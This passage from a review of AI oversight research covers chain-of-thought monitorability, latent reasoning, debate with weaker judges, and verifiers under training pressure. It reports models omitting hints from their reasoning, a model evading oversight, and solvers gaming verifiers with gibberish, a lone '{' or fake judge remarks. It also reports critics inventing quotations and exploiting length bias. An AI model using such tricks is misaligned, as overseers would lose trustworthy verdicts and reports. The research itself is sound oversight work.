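Cutting the reasoning off early tests its influence without inserting errors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had models finish from progressively longer beginnings of their own reasoning, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. They found at least one in 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's transcripts on graduate-level science questions. On ethical judgements about everyday situations, the figure was 15% for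 the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The test would miss reasoning that shifts the answer gradually, so these figures probably understate the influence of the text. Still, the ethical judgements are closer than physics problems to a question like "Is this trial clearly flawed?", and in them a single passage seldom had a large effect.

### When the text is enough by itself

One reply to the sceptics is that a verifier often doesn't need to know how the model found its answer. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the text reflects the computation that caused the answer, from observable faithfulness, where the text is valid, rests on evidence and agrees with the answer. A verifier who only wants to know whether the answer is right can check just for observable faithfulness.

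The short proof about the greatest common divisor of 91 and 65, for example, is just as sound even if the model guessed the answer or copied it from a hint.

Checking each step also catches some unfaithful reasoning, even if no one investigates its cause. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models solving hard maths problems sometimes made an illogical leap to the right answer and presented it as a rigorous proof. When asked separately, the same models called the step illogical. In the reversed comparisons, models often gave different release dates for the same film depending on which answer they were defending. At least one of those dates is false, so a verifier who checks facts can find an error.

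The reply fails when every statement is true and the fault is an omission, as in the biased caffeine review. The model never claims in that transcript that it judged every trial by the same standard, so a line-by-line check finds nothing wrong. Requiring a solver to state probabilities in a debate helps because it puts the missing claim in the text.

The reply also doesn't help someone who reads the reasoning in order to predict the model's behaviour. A valid proof shows that the theorem is true, but not whether the model would have cheated if it hadn't found a proof.

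### Text as working memory

The other reply is that on hard tasks a model has to use what it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. If the stack has 100 layers and each completes one stage of a calculation, a single pass can't complete a calculation with 300 stages that each depend on the one before. The model has to write down an intermediate result, because writing is the only way to return information to the bottom of the stack.

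Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use their written reasoning as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud, which a model could lose through training or suppress when it has a reason to.

The hint experiments tested only the propensity. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't difficult enough to require written reasoning. Copying an answer from a hint takes no working memory, however hard the question is, so Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions doesn't count against the working-memory argument. A better test makes the hint itself hard to use, as Dhoot did with 11 models, repeating earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint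 required computation, they gave its answer without mentioning it barely more often than they would have chosen that answer without the hint.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind has helped turn the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", meaning that someone who reads their reasoning can usually detect the behaviour in question. It also found that models are more monitorable when they think for longer. Monitorability is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a text can reveal what a model is doing without fully explaining why.

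The argument has limits, most of which Korbak and colleagues point out. It shows only that some of the reasoning must be in the text, so the model could write out harmless steps and do the rest internally. The model could also come to use words in ways that people can't decode. And the threshold for "sufficiently difficult" rises as models improve. Anwar and colleagues write that recent frontier models can already do enough without written reasoning to cast doubt on the future of monitoring it.

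The two newest examples suggest that a verifier shouldn't rely on a model's habit of writing out its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes its reasoning out but can omit information when told to. According to TNW (2026), when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Neither finding shows that the models can do long tasks without writing. Training can also strengthen or weaken the link between the written reasoning and the answer.

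### Which reply covers which task

The two replies cover different tasks, and some tasks fall outside both.

| Task | Does the text establish the answer? | Must the model use the text? |
|---|---|---|
| A complete proof | Yes | Only if finding it takes many dependent steps |
| A long calculation with every step shown | Yes, if the inputs are right | Yes |
| The whole caffeine review | Only if the model treated all trials alike | Yes, for the list of trials and the pooled result |
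| Whether one trial is clearly flawed | Only in part | No |
| A multiple-choice answer with a simple hint | Only if the argument is valid without the hint | No |
| Whether the model will cheat next time | No | Only if cheating takes long planning |

The caffeine review shows why the length of a task can be misleading. No current model could assess hundreds of trials and pool their results without writing anything down, so the pooled figure almost certainly depends on the written list of trials. But deciding whether to put a trial on that list takes so little reasoning that a model can do it before writing any reasons, and the reasons it then gives may not be the real ones. A transcript of 10,000 steps may therefore be faithful as a whole but unfaithful in the small judgements on which the result depends.

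A researcher could adapt the reversed questions to check such judgements without trusting the stated reasons. For example, they could give the model two versions of a trial report that differ only in whether caffeine helps or harms. If the model finds a disqualifying flaw mainly in the version where caffeine harms, the reported result is influencing its judgement of the method, whatever reasons it writes. This check takes extra computation but almost no human work, though someone has to suspect the bias first.

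### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

The working-memory argument depends on the model having to write in words, which latent reasoning models don't have to do. An ordinary model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, into a word and then reads the word back in. A latent reasoning model feeds the vector straight back in instead, so it can carry out a long calculation and print only the answer.

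The four proposals would then have no steps for a critic to score, an opponent to dispute, or a translator to put into logic. The model could still write a proof or a full transcript after reaching its answer, and a verifier could check that as before. So the reply about justification would still hold, but the reply about working memory would not.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied how much of a model's reasoning people could still recover. They trained two small language models with Coconut and CODI, two latent methods that each replace written steps with six vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when they skipped the vectors. The methods' better scores seem to have come from the training and not, as earlier researchers had thought, from the vectors searching through many possibilities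 at once.

The models did need the vectors for school arithmetic. To read the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten words or numbers closest to each one and searched the lists for the expected calculation. In one problem, Carmen completes three crosswords that take 10 minutes each and eight sudokus that take 5 minutes each, and the model has to find her total time. The lists contained 30 (the minutes for the crosswords), then 40 (the minutes for the sudokus), then 70 (the total). Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of the correct answers, depending on the model and method.

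That is encouraging but easy to overrate. The problems take at most eight steps, and the training taught the models to reproduce written solutions, so the vectors would probably have something in common with those solutions anyway. Searching for expected steps also requires someone to know them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed another method that proposes a step, then changes the question and checks whether the vector changes to match. It recovered a solution for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. A verifier could therefore treat a failure to recover any steps as a warning, but wouldn't learn from it where the mistake was.

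For now, these models improve efficiency more than ability. On the arithmetic problems, the larger model was right 59% of the time when it reasoned in words and 56% with CODI, the better latent method, which used less than half as many tokens. If the accuracy gap closes in large models, developers will have a financial reason to drop the written steps.

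## Whether a weaker judge reaches the right verdict

A judge can still reach the wrong verdict when the written reasoning contains everything that produced the answer. The theorems on debate assume that the judge gets the last small question right. To find out whether real judges do, researchers pick questions with known answers, have strong models argue about them, and count how often a weaker model or a non-expert reaches the right verdict. In the recent experiments below, researchers instructed the models to argue but did not train them to win.

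Results before 2025 were mixed and depended largely on whether the judge could see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, and their debates helped the judge answer questions about it. People judged these debates better than models did. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used model judges and a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judges, they didn't consistently do better with a debate than when answering alone. Some of the earlier gain therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't look up.

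### A critic for an answer the judge can see

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. The same model, acting as critic, read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree. Both argued for their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone, which researchers call consultancy.

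The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded with test cases, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of transformed grids.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight however many there are of each. The F1 score for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the judge's approvals that went to correct solutions and the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. The F1 score for wrong solutions uses the judge's rejections in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves everything, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 scores are 75 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.5.

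The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when a critic took part. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge (%) | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, no critic (%) | Checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
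| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

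Macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge approves fewer solutions. In the example with 60 correct solutions, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 49.5, well above a judge that approves everything, although it would be right less often. This doesn't seem to explain the gains here, because judges in the three successful pairs approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. On the programming tasks, adding a second adviser instead of a critic didn't close the gap.

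### Why the critic helped only some judges

Elasky and colleagues trace the split partly to whether the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. The debaters in all five pairs found checking easier than solving, so that alone isn't enough.

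The judge must also check the criticism instead of repeating it. When the judge, gpt-oss-20B, saw only the proposer's argument, it worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic added, that share fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised both sides' claims.

Even the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. That is fine if the critic is honest. But these critics had no incentive to mislead, so the results are little evidence of how a judge would do with a critic that tries to mislead it.

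Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who also read the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single verdict. Rebuttals could still help in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

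Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming tasks, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability.

### People who start with the wrong belief

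A judge can test a program by running it on an input, but many claims are harder to check. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Non-expert judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

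About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, which the debate had to overcome. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. The researchers also tested a single adviser, whom they assigned to the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. In these sessions accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change, but the adviser made people more confident.

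The study's 507 human judges were spread over five experiments. The percentages imply that about 90 of them judged the debates in the main comparison, so the improvement amounts to a net gain of about 15 correct judges. The judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

The judges' confidence gave some indication of when to trust them. Across the main debate experiment and the group discussions, 61.3% of individual verdicts after the debate were right. This rose to 75% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. An overseer could accept those and send the rest to an expert, much as they could use a critic's scores to choose which steps need a resource-intensive check.

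The way a debater argues can sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. A model rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to anchor the judge on an early claim, without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers kept only the rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

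Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves may explain some of this gap. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A useful next experiment would test whether telling judges to look for such evidence makes them more accurate.

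### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to model judges.

| Judge | Correct before the debate (%) | Correct after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

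Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance (*p* = .068).

The comparison between people and models in the paper's title is uneven. Most of the models probably knew the facts from their training data, which left little for the debate to correct. All five larger models were still far more accurate than people after the debate.

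To start the models from a similar position, Carro and colleagues told them to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's. Among copies of Claude given the false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt also included an instruction to revise the belief if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief might have found the debate unconvincing, or it might have been following the instruction to hold that belief.

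### Adding more judges

Majority voting improves accuracy much less in real panels of judges than it would if their verdicts were independent. If each such verdict had a 57.6% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 94% of the time.

When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and took a majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, the best result for people. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than from grouping the judges, since individual judges in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy.

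Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't significantly improve accuracy, and panels of seven did no better. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The minority tended to give in whether or not it was right. Without a consensus requirement, the only copy with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only copy with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time.

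In panels of different models, that pattern reversed, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. They didn't test voting in diverse panels.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula that explains why extra judges add so little. For *K* judges, each with error rate *ε* and with an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/*K*. If the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If *ρ* is one half, no panel, however large, has a lower variance than two independent judges. In the experiments, the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

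When a panel averages numerical scores, one malfunctioning judge can pull the average arbitrarily far. *RoPoLL* replaces the average with a robust estimate that can tolerate bad scores from up to half the panel, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

### From short debates to a long transcript

The two main studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

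| | Elasky and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Programs and grid puzzles | Statements about little-known technology |
| Judges | Weaker models | Non-experts and models |
| Sides | The critic chooses | The researchers assign them |
| What the judge can check | The solution itself | Only the arguments, against what the judge already knows |

Whether models choose their sides or are assigned them changes what an experiment measures. A critic that chooses its side gives an honest second opinion, which may be mistaken. With assigned sides, one debater always defends a falsehood, which is closer to the danger that debate is meant to address. But assigned sides also make the single adviser look worse than it would in practice, because an adviser instructed to defend a falsehood is less useful than one that defends the answer it believes.

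*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two models that disagree look for the exact point on which their answers depend, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The judge's ability matters less than in standard debate because the judge can usually accept the answer on which the models agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method.

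Neither of the two main studies used a long transcript or had the debaters narrow their dispute to one step, which is what doubly-efficient debate does. The programming tasks come closest, because a failing input reduces the question about a whole program to a single test. But the judge could still read the entire program, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge can't read all of it.

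The people in the other study read about 600 words of argument over a fact they couldn't look up. In the caffeine review, that is like asking a layperson whether a trial has a clear methodological flaw, which is much harder than comparing the trial's start and end dates. People would probably be far more accurate if every dispute ended in a question about dates, but these experiments didn't test that, and some disputes would still end in a question about flaws.

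### Errors that most judges share

High average accuracy wouldn't be enough for a long debate, because the debaters influence which question the judge gets. Suppose people answer 99% of the 10,000 small questions in the caffeine review correctly, but most people take "half a semester" to mean six weeks. A debater who wants to include a four-week trial can steer the dispute to that phrase and usually win.

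Researchers call this judge hacking, and *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the result, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The jury's value depends on its worst-case performance across all the claims that a dishonest debater could steer towards.

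The jury has to be diverse because, when most potential jurors share an error, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. The same is true of repeated votes by one model. If 60% of potential jurors misread "half a semester", a majority of 101 jurors will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Suppose three groups of experts are each wrong about a different 10% of the questions. Three jurors from the same group are all wrong on 10% of the questions, but if one juror comes from each group, at least two are right on every question. The majority is still wrong wherever two groups share a misconception, and a capable dishonest debater would look for those questions.

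In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute suggest changing the debate instead of the jury. They assume that people are wrong about at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction *ε* of all questions and replace people's answers to them with his own. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. The real errors are one such set, so they can't be the reason she wins.

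Bob can't list every question he would mark, so the judge cross-examines a frozen copy of him and tests a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't mark too many.

It is hard to decide which questions a limit on people's error rate should cover. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. The limit could instead cover the questions that debates reach, which the researchers can observe, but then someone has to find out how often people are wrong about those.

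A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure this without knowing the right answers. The respondent said that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes check a sample. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the method stops producing useful work and then lower it a little, though the respondent conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

The same commenter worried that Bob might use his whole allowance on one topic. The questions about a single clinical trial are a tiny fraction of the questions people could face, so Bob could mark them all, and Alice could then not prove any claim about that trial that depends on human judgement.

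## Whether a check survives training against it

The judges in the last section evaluated arguments from models that had not been trained to win. Developers also want to use such verdicts as training rewards, which gives the solver thousands of chances to learn what the verifier gets wrong. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary solutions can still fail when a solver is trained against it.

Suppose a verifier judges every ordinary solution correctly but always accepts one odd kind of wrong solution, which the solver writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test on 1,000 solutions has a 90% chance of missing the error. In training, though, these wrong solutions earn full reward on problems that the solver can't solve, so they become more common. If their share doubled every round, they would make up most of the solver's output after 13 rounds.

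### Training a solver and a deceiver together

One response is to keep retraining the verifier on the solver's latest tricks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI to address a readability problem, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths and rewarded it only for right answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

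To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between this model, as the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that do. Each round has two stages:

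1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover, in both roles, against that verifier.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next verifier. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right but it misread the question, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75.

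Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so learning to fool a small model also seems to have made that prover better at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

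The helpful prover ended up as easy to check as the original model, but its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a model trained solely for right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

The verifier's size also affected training, which became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

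Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the ordinary game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation is also poor evidence of how the solver reached its answer, so the method suits tasks where checking the written solution is enough.

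Both methods need problems with known answers to train the verifier.

### Frozen verifiers and the errors that matter

Most training uses a frozen verifier, which doesn't change as the solver learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the solver can learn to trigger the errors.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. If a verifier accepts a fraction *a* of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong solution shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%, 70% of the difference remains. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without the reversals. Some models tolerate much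 less, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

Errors that the solver can trigger do far more damage. When researchers planted a flaw that made a verifier accept wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in normal training.

Solvers also find flaws that nobody planted. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small verifier that did well in ordinary tests held up for about 450 rounds of training. The solver then learned to pass by writing a single symbol, such as "{", or long gibberish.

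Step verifiers have the same weakness, even those that do well on ProcessBench. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), researchers used the step scores of one such verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, as the reward. The solver stopped marking its final answers, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding a reward for right answers didn't prevent the collapse. The verifier did no harm when the researchers based the reward on the final answer and used the step scores only as a baseline to compare it with.

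In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a solver trained on step scores alone collapsed after about 30 rounds into empty or very short responses, which the verifier scored highly. When trained against another step verifier, the solver put its whole solution into one long step. Both tricks leave fewer steps in which the verifier could find a fault, which is probably why they worked.

A stronger judge can help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to answer medical questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their scores on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, their scores were still improving when training ended. But a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as the judge.

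### Debate as the reward

A critic that learns alongside the solver could expose new tricks as they appear, and it doesn't need known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests this idea. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts provide the reward.

The solver, Alice, is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed during training. The judge alone could solve about 66% of the problems, which resemble those in a selective American maths competition. Alice started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

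Alice writes a solution, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique. The judge reads both and decides, eight times independently, whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without a critic. In both cases they used the true answers only to measure progress. In a third version, they rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, to show how much improvement was possible.

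| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 | Accuracy holds |
| True answers | 77.3 | Accuracy holds |

At their peaks, debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers.

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the true answers. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

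(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FP* count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* count the wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its verdicts are 87% accurate, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.69. If the solver then becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts all 70 right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 73%, but the coefficient falls to 0.27.

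This score fell steadily with the judge alone, while Alice's reward rose, but stayed level for much longer with a critic. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because the researchers could locate the peak of 72.6% only by looking at the true answers. A developer training a model to write literature reviews would see only the reward, and wouldn't know when to stop training because the reward would keep rising after the reviews had started to get worse.

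### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to write as if she had already won. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes next, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may type it later, among the others. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't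 find flaws".

In the debates, Bob's successful critiques usually pointed to a step that Alice had skipped or couldn't justify. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, but this rarely won him a majority of the verdicts. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because he got more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Alice's rewards also taught her to ignore a prompt that told her to give wrong answers, and she reached a similar peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because they didn't try it on a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training.

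They also tried having Alice write short, numbered steps, to make her work easier to check without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, so the steps didn't protect the judge she was learning to fool.

### Why critiques had to be short

In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards longer text, and Bob had learned to exploit that. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a set length, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

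The 150-word limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can easily explain within it that a trial lasted four weeks instead of six, but may need more words to explain a subtle flaw in the trial's statistics. A word limit would matter less in doubly-efficient debate, where the critic only has to name a step.

In this experiment, the judge had to rule on the final answer instead of a single step. That is harder, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. A judge who accepts that Bob has found a flaw may have to solve the whole problem to know who should win.

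A word limit doesn't stop a critic from lying either. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, Bob often invented quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge.

### An experiment in which the critic fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and Kenton and colleagues compare the two. The solver's accuracy rose here too, and when the judge was weak, it rose more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

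The solver could keep improving because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favors getting the answer right.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one judge held up and the other didn't.

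| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the solver at the start | Largely within the solver's ability |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or more than 500 words |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could solve most of their problems, which is probably why they limited the length of its reasoning. Difficulty matters because an honest critic should win only when the solution is wrong. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic should win one debate in 20, and can win more only by misleading the judge, whereas about a third of debates contain a real error if 65% are right.

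The rules probably mattered at least as much. In both experiments, the critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, their critic dominated the judge too. Neither team tried the other's problems under its own rules, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed. Wells and colleagues also used only one random seed, so chance may have affected their results.

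### Whether the critic has to learn

Training a critic makes the process slower and harder to balance. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied whether a fixed critic would be enough. It trained no models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results.

The researchers then imitated training by drawing *n* solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*. A larger *n* stands for more training. The top-scoring solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being kept when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. They could imitate the critic's training in the same way, by keeping the critique that lowered the judge's score the most.

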